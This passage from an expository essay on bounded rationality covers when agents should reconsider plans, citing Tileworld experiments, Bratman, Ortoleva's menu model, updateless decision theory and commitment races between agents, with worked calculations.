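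Kinny and Georgeff found that bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, and that cautious agents could do better when it changed fast and planning was quick. Longer planning times favoured the bold agents. Bold agents that planned again if their target vanished did better than those that kept heading for it, because they avoided pointless journeys without planning at every step. In the terms of Bratman and colleagues, these replanning agents had a filter override with a single condition.

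Schut and Wooldridge's *Principles of Intention Reconsideration* later compared bold and cautious agents on a 20-by-20 grid. A hole lasted between 240 and 960 of the agent's steps at the slowest setting, and between 3 and 12 at the fastest, where the world moved 80 times as quickly. When planning took no time, the bold agent did better in slow worlds, and the cautious agent did better once the world moved more than about 28 times as fast as the agent. When planning took four steps, the cautious agent suffered most.

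Oddly, the bold agent sometimes did better even when planning took no time. An agent that thinks instantly and correctly can't lose by thinking again, so the agents were probably not choosing the best holes. They always chose the nearest one. Simari and Parsons show in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent* why this can be a mistake. If two holes are equally near but one is close to a group of others, the agent should go to the one near the group. A cautious agent reconsiders more often, so it also applies a poor rule more often, and some of the bold agent's advantage may have come from making fewer bad decisions.

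In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated Kinny and Georgeff's comparison in a richer Tileworld. Her agent had more to deliberate about because it had to watch its fuel, could carry several tiles, and earned more for matching a tile's shape to a hole. She tested 14 levels of commitment, from an agent that stopped to assess every change it noticed to one that seldom reconsidered before finishing its plan. She tested each level at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials in each condition, each long enough for the agent to move 80,000 squares.

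The most committed agent scored higher on average at every rate of change. The gain was small in the slowest world, rose to a peak as the world sped up, and then fell. Pollack explains that a slow world presents few new options, and the agent has time to consider them. As the world speeds up, the agent has more options and less time to consider them, so ignoring most of them saves more. But in a very fast world, the agent can complete only a few tasks, so missing a good one matters more.

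The difference between the two agents was statistically significant except at the slowest and fastest rates. In the slowest world, scores varied widely because an agent could sometimes complete every task. In the fastest, both agents did very badly. Pollack also found that beyond a certain point, more commitment didn't improve results. She describes the advantage as "not enormous". It also depends on how long her agent took to deliberate, and Schut and Wooldridge's results with planning that takes no time suggest that it could disappear for an agent that thinks faster.

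An agent that worked out the best response to every situation beforehand wouldn't need to think during the task, but this approach faces the same obstacle as Pollock's plans for a whole future. Even the simplified Tileworld has 4,608 possible situations on a 3 by 3 grid and about $10^{32}$ on a 10 by 10 grid. Simari and Parsons therefore tested approximations, some of which considered only the nearest few holes. These did better than a planning agent on a 7 by 7 grid but worse on a 20 by 20 grid.

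### Rules for reopening a plan

The simplest rule between bold and cautious is to reconsider at fixed intervals, and Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that did this. The best interval depends on both the cost of thinking and the rate of change. Suppose each reconsideration costs $c$, relevant changes arrive at a low average rate $\lambda$, and each one costs the agent $L$ per minute until she notices it. If she reconsiders every $k$ minutes, she will take $k/2$ minutes on average to notice a change. Her total cost per minute is about

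$$\frac{c}{k}+\frac{\lambda L k}{2},\qquad\text{which is lowest at}\qquad k^*=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda L}}.$$

With $c=2$, $\lambda=0.01$ and $L=4$, she should reconsider every ten minutes. If changes came four times as often, she should reconsider every five minutes, and if the penalty for thinking, $c$, were four times as large, every twenty minutes.

Cariani objects that the passage of time does not make a plan worth reopening. An agent that reconsiders its plans on a schedule will do so even when nothing has changed, and will ignore an important change that happens just after it has reconsidered.

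Schut and Wooldridge's agent instead estimates whether reconsidering is worthwhile. It compares its distance from the target with the average distance to a square on the grid, divided by the number of holes it expects to have appeared since it last deliberated. It continues with its plan if

$$\text{distance to target}<\frac{\text{average distance}}{\text{expected new holes}}.$$

Suppose the target is 8 steps away and the average distance is 12. If the agent expects one new hole, it continues, because 8 is less than 12. If it expects two, it reconsiders, because 8 is more than 6, which is 12 divided by 2. If the target were only 5 steps away, it would continue even when expecting two. An agent that has almost reached its target is unlikely to find a closer hole.

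When planning took no time, this agent did better than both the bold and the cautious agents at every rate of change. As planning took longer, its score came close to the bold agent's, but it took far fewer steps. Schut and Wooldridge count this as a success, which is right only if taking fewer steps is itself an advantage.

The estimate is also crude. It assumes that two new holes halve the distance to the nearest one, whereas two holes placed at random around an agent reduce it by only about 20% on average. Cariani points out that the rule ignores how valuable the holes are and how close the new ones happen to be. The rule also ignores planning time. Schut and Wooldridge report that their agent reconsidered more readily when planning took longer, because more holes could appear while it planned. But longer planning also makes each reconsideration take longer, which is a reason to reconsider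 less often.

Pollack and Ringuette's original override compared scores. The agent reconsidered if a new hole was worth more than its target by at least a set number of points. Cariani wants a rule that applies outside Tileworld. It would be natural to compare how desirable the two options are overall, but working that out is what deliberation is for, so the check would cost almost as much as deliberating. He proposes that the agent should check single features that it already knows or can estimate at almost no cost. If $d_i$ measures one such feature and $\tau_i$ is the threshold for it, the agent reconsiders when, for at least one feature,

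$$d_i(\text{new option})-d_i(\text{current plan})>\tau_i.$$

Suppose the agent is heading for a hole worth 3 points, a hole worth 7 appears, and the threshold for points is 3. The difference is 4, which is above the threshold, so the agent compares the two holes fully, including distance and anything else that matters. It would ignore a hole worth 5, because the difference is only 2. The features can also reflect the agent's wider goals. If it has 98 points and wants to reach 100 as soon as possible, a nearby hole worth 2 may be better than a distant one worth 7. An agent that checked only scores would miss this, but it could treat "enough to reach the target score" as a feature.

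Cariani's rule makes predictable mistakes because it applies a separate threshold to each feature. If the thresholds are 3 points and 3 steps, the agent ignores a hole worth 2 points more and 2 steps closer, even though it is better in both respects. The agent does stop to consider a 7-point hole at the far end of the grid, which it will probably reject. Any quick check must make some mistakes, so these don't refute the rule, but how often they happen matters. Cariani calls for simulations to compare his rule with the alternatives.

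### Simple rules and shorter menus

People also use rules to limit how much they have to think about. An online essay on precommitment compares two women, Mary and Jane, who both object to paying for factory farming but not to eating meat. Mary judges each meal on its merits. At a restaurant, she wonders who supplies the meat, how they treat their animals, and whether her order will affect what the restaurant buys. The waiter is unlikely to know, so she orders mushrooms. When her friend offers her the rest of his steak, she has to consider whether accepting it will lead him to order more meat in future. Jane simply doesn't eat animal products, so she only needs to know whether a dish contains any.

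Jane gives up some meat that she could have eaten with a clear conscience. Suppose one meal in ten includes such meat, eating it is worth 5 to either woman, and the effort of investigating a meal subtracts 1. Mary, who investigates every meal, then averages 0.1 · 5 − 1 = −0.5 per meal compared with Jane. She would do better than Jane only if more than one meal in five included such meat.

The essay also argues that Mary will make worse decisions by her own standards. She often can't get reliable answers, and since she likes meat, she will tend to interpret doubtful evidence in favour of eating it. Each exception may make the next one easier. This second argument depends on temptation, so it resembles the case for resolute choice. The essay offers no data on how often one exception leads to another. The first argument would apply even to someone who didn't like meat but sometimes had a practical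 reason to eat it.

Jane's rule is a plan, since she could order a steak without penalty. It works like a filter with no override. She could add an override for easy cases, such as meat grown without animals, and still not investigate every meal as Mary does. An exception that needed more thought, like the one for a friend's leftovers, would bring back the problem her rule solves.

Ortoleva (2008), in *The Price of Flexibility*, models people who choose a shorter menu to avoid thinking. His example is a woman choosing a phone company. Company A has three calling plans, B has those and three more, and C has all six and 34 more. She prefers B to A because B is more likely to have a plan that suits her, but she may prefer B to C because choosing from 40 plans is too much work.

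In the simplest case, she values a menu $A$ at

$$W(A)=E\Big[\max_{x\in A}u_s(x)\Big]-C(A).$$

The first term is Kreps's value of flexibility, where $s$ is the taste she will turn out to have. The second, $C(A)$, is what she loses by having to choose from the menu, which is zero if the menu has only one option. Suppose each calling plan's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, independently of the others, and she loses 1 for each plan she considers.

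| Company | Plans | Expected value of the best | Cost of thinking | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 75.0 | 3 | 72.0 |
| B | 6 | 85.7 | 6 | 79.7 |
| C | 40 | 97.6 | 40 | 57.6 |

Ortoleva calls an agent *thinking averse* if she would never lose a preference for a single option over a menu because thinking was costly rather than free. He divides the cost of thinking into the cost of searching through the menu, which rises with the number of options, and the cost of working out her own preferences. For example, an agent choosing a calling plan may have to predict how much she will talk, unless one plan is cheapest however much she talks.

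If she could choose company C, look at six of its plans and ignore the rest, C would be worth as much to her as B. Ortoleva notes that in an earlier model by Haluk Ergin and Todd Sarver, where the agent chooses how much to think, the effort of thinking never makes her prefer a smaller menu. Ortoleva's own model therefore applies only if a long menu makes her think more than she would like, perhaps because she finds it hard to ignore options once she has them.

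An experiment by Salgado, which Ortoleva describes, suggests that this is true of some people. Participants had to choose one of 50 lotteries, but could first ask a computer to replace the set with five of them picked at random. They couldn't see the five before deciding. Of the participants, 48% asked for the smaller set, compared with 32% when the original set had 25 lotteries. Fear of regret doesn't seem to explain this, because people behaved much the same whether or not they expected to learn which lottery had been best.

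These participants could have read any five lotteries and chosen the best. Asking the computer for a smaller set gave them no better options and prevented them from looking at the rest. Some may have wanted that restriction because they doubted they would stop at five. For them, the smaller set was a commitment device against thinking too much, whereas a decision to read only five would have been a plan.

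### Keeping a plan one would now reject

Rosie's behaviour on the busy day may seem irrational. She knows about the better tube and would choose it if she thought about it, yet she installs the one she brought. Bratman quotes Donald Davidson's view that an intention is "like an interim report", based on what the agent believes at the time. On this view, Rosie has no general reason to follow her plan once those beliefs turn out to be wrong.

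Bratman replies that we should count the agent's net gain from reconsidering. On the busy day, if Rosie thinks and then switches, she gains 1 from switching but loses 2 by thinking, which leaves her 1 worse off than if she had carried on. Switching without thinking looks better, but it isn't really available to her, because she doesn't know that the spare tube is better until she has thought about it.

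This reply seems to require Rosie to know in advance how much she would gain. Bratman answers that people don't usually deliberate about whether to deliberate. They rely on habits, such as noticing when something looks seriously wrong. He judges these habits by how well they satisfy a person's rational desires in the long run. If Rosie's habit is good enough by this test, it is reasonable for her to follow it, and therefore to carry out a sound plan that it led her not to reopen. This holds even on the quiet day, when the habit makes her miss a gain of 0.8.

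The philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected to moral theories that judge acts by rules and rules by their results. He thought that if someone can see that breaking a useful rule would do more good in a particular case, following it would be mere "rule worship". Bratman avoids a similar objection by limiting his argument to agents who don't stop to think. Suppose Rosie has already thought about it and knows that the old tube is slightly better. She can't recover the 2 she lost by thinking, and switching now gains her 1, so she should switch. She may have been wrong to reopen the question, but that is no reason to ignore the answer. Any arrangements that depend on the original plan still count against switching, because she would have to change them too.

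Bratman's argument therefore doesn't support resolute choice by an agent who has reconsidered and now prefers something else. He attributes to McClennen a broader view that extends the same reasoning to such an agent. Bratman thinks his own narrower view is better for people, who can reflect on their rules, but that the broader one may suit the design of artificial agents. A designer looking for a bounded-optimal program may accept some bad decisions if avoiding them would make the program do worse in other situations.

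A stubborn person could also use Bratman's argument to defend any plan by claiming that reconsidering it isn't worth her time. Her claim can be tested against how well her habits of reconsidering have worked in the past. Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent could adjust its own override, making it less sensitive after too much fruitless deliberation and more sensitive after too many missed opportunities. But the agent observes all of its fruitless deliberation and may never find out about the good options it ignored. If it learned only from the mistakes it noticed, it would reconsider less and less. It could correct for this by occasionally examining an option that its override would normally ignore and checking whether it should have switched.

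## Committing before the thinking is finished, among other agents

Rosie lost a little time when she stopped to think about a spare picture tube, but her pause didn't affect the tube. Another agent, however, can take advantage of her if it can see or predict that she will adapt to whatever she learns. She may then do better to commit before she has finished thinking. Good's theorem doesn't rule this out, because it assumes that nobody else changes course when the decision-maker becomes informed.

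### A policy chosen before the coin lands

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a trustworthy being called Omega that can predict people's choices. Omega tells an agent that it has tossed a fair coin, which came up tails, and asks her for $100. If the coin had come up heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay after tails. She will never meet Omega again.

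Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected gain of

$$\tfrac12(-100)+\tfrac12(10{,}000)=4{,}950$$

dollars. If she had known about the game in time, she could have signed a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if she refused to pay. But she hears about it only after the coin has landed, when paying costs her $100 and gains her nothing. The hitchhiker who paid her driver at least owed her rescue to being someone who would pay. This agent gets nothing in return, because the prize depended on a result that didn't occur.

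An *updateless agent* pays anyway. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) described such an agent a few months later, before the name existed. Let $P$ be the agent's prior, meaning her probabilities before she observes anything, and let $U(w,\pi)$ be her utility in world $w$ if she follows policy $\pi$. She chooses

$$\pi^*=\operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi}\sum_w P(w)\,U(w,\pi)$$

and then acts as $\pi^*$ prescribes for whatever she observes. An ordinary agent who sees tails drops the worlds where the coin landed heads, so she compares −100 with 0 and refuses. The updateless agent keeps both in the sum.

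She can still use information. If she wins a prize for pressing a button of the same colour as a light, her best policy is to press red when the light is red and blue when it is blue. She has to look at the light to follow that policy, but she doesn't rank the policies again after looking.

Her choice depends heavily on her prior. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines a rival being that gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse Omega. If an agent will meet one of the two, and the chance that it is the rival is $r$, paying Omega is the better policy only if

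$$4{,}950\,(1-r)>10{,}000\,r,$$

so $r$ must be below about 33%. She still has to use the prior value of $r$ once Omega is standing in front of her.

Omega could use a fact of arithmetic instead of a coin. Suppose it asks the agent for $100 if the trillionth digit of π is odd, and gives her $10,000 if the digit is even and it predicts that she would have paid had it been odd. If she has not calculated the digit, she can treat both cases as equally likely and decide to pay. If she calculates it first and acts on the answer, she will refuse when it is odd, and Omega, having foreseen this, will give her nothing when it is even. By her earlier beliefs, calculating the digit first loses her an expected $4,950.

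If she also needed the digit for a quiz, she could plan to use it there and ignore it with Omega, but she would have to foresee both situations. A perfect reasoner never faces this problem because she has always known the digit. A bounded agent has to decide how much to think before she settles her policy.

### The race to commit

Unlike Omega, which sets the terms of its game and has nothing to win, the agents in Kokotajlo's *The Commitment Races problem* (2019) are trying to influence each other. Kokotajlo assumes that they choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how a situation arose. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and will give in to a credible threat unless it is worried enough about its reputation. Whoever learns of the other's commitment therefore has reason to yield, so each has reason to commit before finding out whether the other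 has.

In the game of Chicken, for example, two drivers head straight for each other. Each driver gets 4 for going straight while the other yields, 1 for yielding while the other goes straight, and 0 for a crash. A driver can commit to going straight by throwing her steering wheel out of the window in plain view.

Suppose one driver can either commit now without looking, or pause to see what the other has done. There is a chance $p$ that the other has already committed. There is a further chance $q$ that it will commit during her pause, unless it first sees that she has committed. If she commits blind, she crashes if the other has already committed and otherwise wins, so she can expect

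$$p\cdot 0+(1-p)\cdot 4=4(1-p).$$

If she looks first, she yields to any commitment made by the end of the pause. If there is none, she commits and wins. She can then expect

$$(p+q)\cdot 1+(1-p-q)\cdot 4=4-3(p+q).$$

Committing blind is better when $p<3q$.

| Already committed, $p$ | Commits during the pause, $q$ | Commit blind | Look first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.6 | 3.4 |
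| 0.1 | 0.5 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.2 |

She gains 1 by looking if the other had already committed, because she yields instead of crashing. She loses 3 by looking if the other commits during the pause, because she yields instead of winning. If $q$ is zero, looking can't hurt her, as in Good's theorem.

The calculation assumes that commitments are irrevocable, that looking is free and reveals any commitment, and that a driver who sees one before making her own always yields. The result also depends on the crash being fairly mild. If the crash were worth −100 instead of 0, she should commit without looking only if $101p<3q$. When $q$ is 10%, $p$ must be below 0.3%.

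The values of $p$ and $q$ depend on how the other driver reasons. Suppose both face the same choice at the same moment. If both look first, each then has an even chance of committing first and can expect 2.5. But a driver who is sure that the other will look can get 4 by committing blind. If both randomise in the same way, the only equilibrium is for each to commit blind 60% of the time. They then crash in 36% of games, and each can expect only 1.6. Both would be better off if neither could commit before looking. As Kokotajlo describes the general problem, agents would benefit collectively from learning more before they commit, but each benefits individually from committing sooner.

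He adds that an agent commits "first" if she does so before learning of the other's commitment, regardless of clock time. She can learn of it just by thinking. If she works out from the other driver's incentives that it will go straight, she has as much reason to yield as if she had seen the steering wheel fly out. She may therefore want to commit before she has thought about the other driver at all.

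### Commitments based on a poor prior

An agent who commits early has to rely on the beliefs she has at the time. Suppose each driver thinks there is a 10% chance that the other has already committed and a 10% chance that the other will commit during a pause. Both commit immediately, each expecting a payoff of 3.6, and they crash. Neither miscalculated, but with more thought each might have realised that the other was reasoning in the same way.

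Even commitments meant to prevent bullying can conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two artificial agents that each modify themselves to punish anyone who makes unfair demands. One judges fairness by the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into a war.

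The two standards can differ a lot. Suppose Ann and Bob are dividing 100 units of a good, and each values every unit equally, except that Bob has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution gives each of them 50. The other standard gives Ann twice as much as Bob, about 67 to 33, because she could have gained up to 100 and he could have gained only up to 50. If each has committed to the standard that is better for them, their demands add up to about 117.

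Kokotajlo is mainly concerned with artificial agents, because they might be able to bind themselves by changing their own code. He calls his claims weakly held and isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, but he now says he is glad he couldn't really commit to anything.

A bounded agent may also have left a possibility out of her prior. Ordinary updating can't correct this, because it only moves probability between possibilities she has already considered. *Open-minded updatelessness* is a proposal for such cases. When the agent becomes aware of a new possibility, she works out what prior she should have had if she had thought of it at the start. She then follows the policy that is best by that prior.

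Suppose the other driver moves first and can predict our driver's policy perfectly. The payoffs are as before, except that a crash is now worth −20. Our driver has considered only ordinary opponents, who go straight if they predict that she will yield and otherwise yield themselves. Against them, her best policy is to go straight whatever happens. She is surprised when the other driver goes straight, and it occurs to her that some drivers may be stubborn and go straight whatever they predict.

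Let $s$ be the probability she should have given at the start to the other driver being stubborn. Always going straight would then have been worth $4(1-s)-20s$. A policy of yielding to a driver who goes straight would have been worth 1, since an ordinary driver would have predicted it and gone straight, just as a stubborn one would. She should therefore yield if $s$ is more than 1/8.

If she decides that $s$ should have been 0.2, she yields. If she decides that it should have been 0.05, she stays on course and crashes, even though she can now be sure that the other driver is stubborn. An agent who updated in the ordinary way would yield in both cases, and an updateless agent who kept her original prior would crash in both.

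Other agents can exploit an open-minded agent. An ordinary driver may go straight because he predicts that seeing this will make an open-minded driver think of stubborn drivers and yield. She could prevent this by revising her policy only when nobody could exploit the revision. But in this example she would then never yield, and if $s$ is 0.2, never yielding is worth −0.8 instead of 1. Defenders of the open-minded rule accept the exploitation because an agent who had known about stubborn drivers from the start would also have planned to yield.

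The race can also restart over who makes whom aware of what. An agent could commit to a threat nobody had thought of, so that its victims revise their priors and conclude that they should have planned to give in. One reply is that others can only make a victim aware of possibilities she would have wanted to consider anyway. But someone may have made the threat only because considering it makes her give in. The rule also includes no method for deciding what prior probability she should have given to meeting a stubborn driver.

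### Using information or keeping an advantage

Open-minded updatelessness doesn't remove the trade-off behind all these cases. An agent who lets her act depend on what another agent does can respond well to it, but the other agent can then influence her through its choice. If her act doesn't depend on that choice, she keeps her strategic advantage but may go straight into a crash she could see coming.

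She can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on what she has learned, others can still influence her through that information. If it doesn't, she is following a policy she settled beforehand, which she still had to choose using a poor prior.

An agent can be updateless about some facts and not others. For example, she could use the results of all her computations but remain updateless about her observations, so she would have no reason to avoid thinking. With this rule she would lose when Omega used a digit of π, which may be acceptable if such games are rare. But another agent might commit before thinking about her and expect her to work out that she should yield.

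No division of this kind is best for every prior. Whether it is safe to use a piece of information depends on how other agents will respond, and two updateless agents with different beliefs about this may choose policies that conflict. In practice, the trade-off may often be mild, because most facts an agent could learn give nobody any influence over her, and she may be able to recognise many of these facts in advance.

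### Would capable agents race?

Some people who have worked on this problem think that a sensible agent would never reward someone for committing first. Suppose two agents are dividing $10, and one of them thinks $5 each is fair. The other demands $6 and threatens to leave them both with nothing if she refuses. She accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demand is worth slightly less than

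$$\tfrac56\cdot 6=5$$

dollars to the other agent. If she accepts any larger demand $d$ with a probability just below $5/d$, no such demand is worth more than $5, however early the other agent commits to it. In the simultaneous game of Chicken, she could similarly yield to a blind commitment just under 62.5% of the time. The other driver could then expect less than the 2.5 it would get if both looked first.

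This policy deters only agents that take it into account before they commit. An agent that committed without considering it, or that sincerely regards $6 as its fair share, will demand $6 anyway, and about one time in six both agents will get nothing. That is still much better than always fighting over one dollar. But when she refuses, she gives up $4 and gains nothing, so she needs to be able to keep to a policy even when breaking it would be better for her.

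How tempting it is to race depends on how often others give in. Suppose a driver who sees a commitment yields only with probability $y$. Committing blind is then better than looking first only if

$$p<(4y-1)\,q.$$

If $y$ is 1/2, $p$ must be less than $q$, and if $y$ is 1/4 or less, committing blind is never better. An agent that expects many others to resist threats therefore has little reason to race. It has more reason to race if it expects them to give in, and it may have to form that expectation before it knows much about them.

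More intelligence might not solve the problem, because an agent's opponents may become more intelligent too. A stronger Go player has a better chance against a fixed opponent, but not against a copy of herself. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) proposed that an artificial superintelligence could escape others' influence by not simulating them until it had committed. An update soon reported a possibly fatal flaw. While working out what to commit to, an agent might accidentally imagine another agent accurately enough to become vulnerable to that agent's threats. The post now claims only that the method could stop a small conflict between commitments from escalating to disaster.

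DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but finds the usual arguments for this overconfident. Conflict harms everyone involved, but an agent that is uncertain about the others may still judge beforehand that the risk is worth taking. Agents may also all see the benefit of an agreement but insist on different ones.

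### Committing to a response

An agent can reduce the danger of committing early by committing to a response instead of a single act. Our driver could commit to going straight unless the other had already committed, in which case she would yield. If she has a device that can reliably detect this, the commitment is worth

$$4(1-p)+p=4-3p.$$

When $p$ and $q$ are both 0.1, this is 3.7, compared with 3.6 for committing blind and 3.4 for looking first. But if the other driver knows that she yields to earlier commitments, it has more reason to make one. If that raised $p$ from 0.1 to more than about 0.13, she would do better with a reputation for committing blind. DiGiovanni makes the same point about conditional commitments in general. They let agents allow for basic contingencies, but each agent still has an incentive to limit how much its decisions depend on the others'.

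Conditional commitments work better when both sides make them. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) describes a 2010 result by Kalai and colleagues for the Prisoner's Dilemma. If each player can commit to cooperating on condition that the other does too, mutual cooperation becomes a stable equilibrium. But the players have to reveal their commitment strategies, or in some versions their source code, which may be impractical.

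According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), conditional commitments are usually much harder for an agent to make alone than unconditional ones, probably because she must bind herself to a more complex pattern of behaviour. Most conditional commitments in society may instead be like legal contracts, which take effect only when several parties consent.

Another proposal combines commitment with a compulsory pause. Agents record their commitments on a shared register and can withdraw them for a fixed period before they become binding. Suppose Alice registers a commitment to go straight, and a second later Bob does the same before seeing hers. Each submits a sealed final decision before the period ends. Because Bob registered later, the rules let him make his decision depend on Alice's, so he can withdraw if she doesn't, and they avoid the crash.

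The delay gives them time to notice that their commitments conflict, which may not be obvious in a more complex game, and to look for an arrangement that is better for both. But the protocol works only if agents can't easily bind themselves outside the register. Bob must also be willing to withdraw, and he may refuse if he wants a reputation for ruthlessness.
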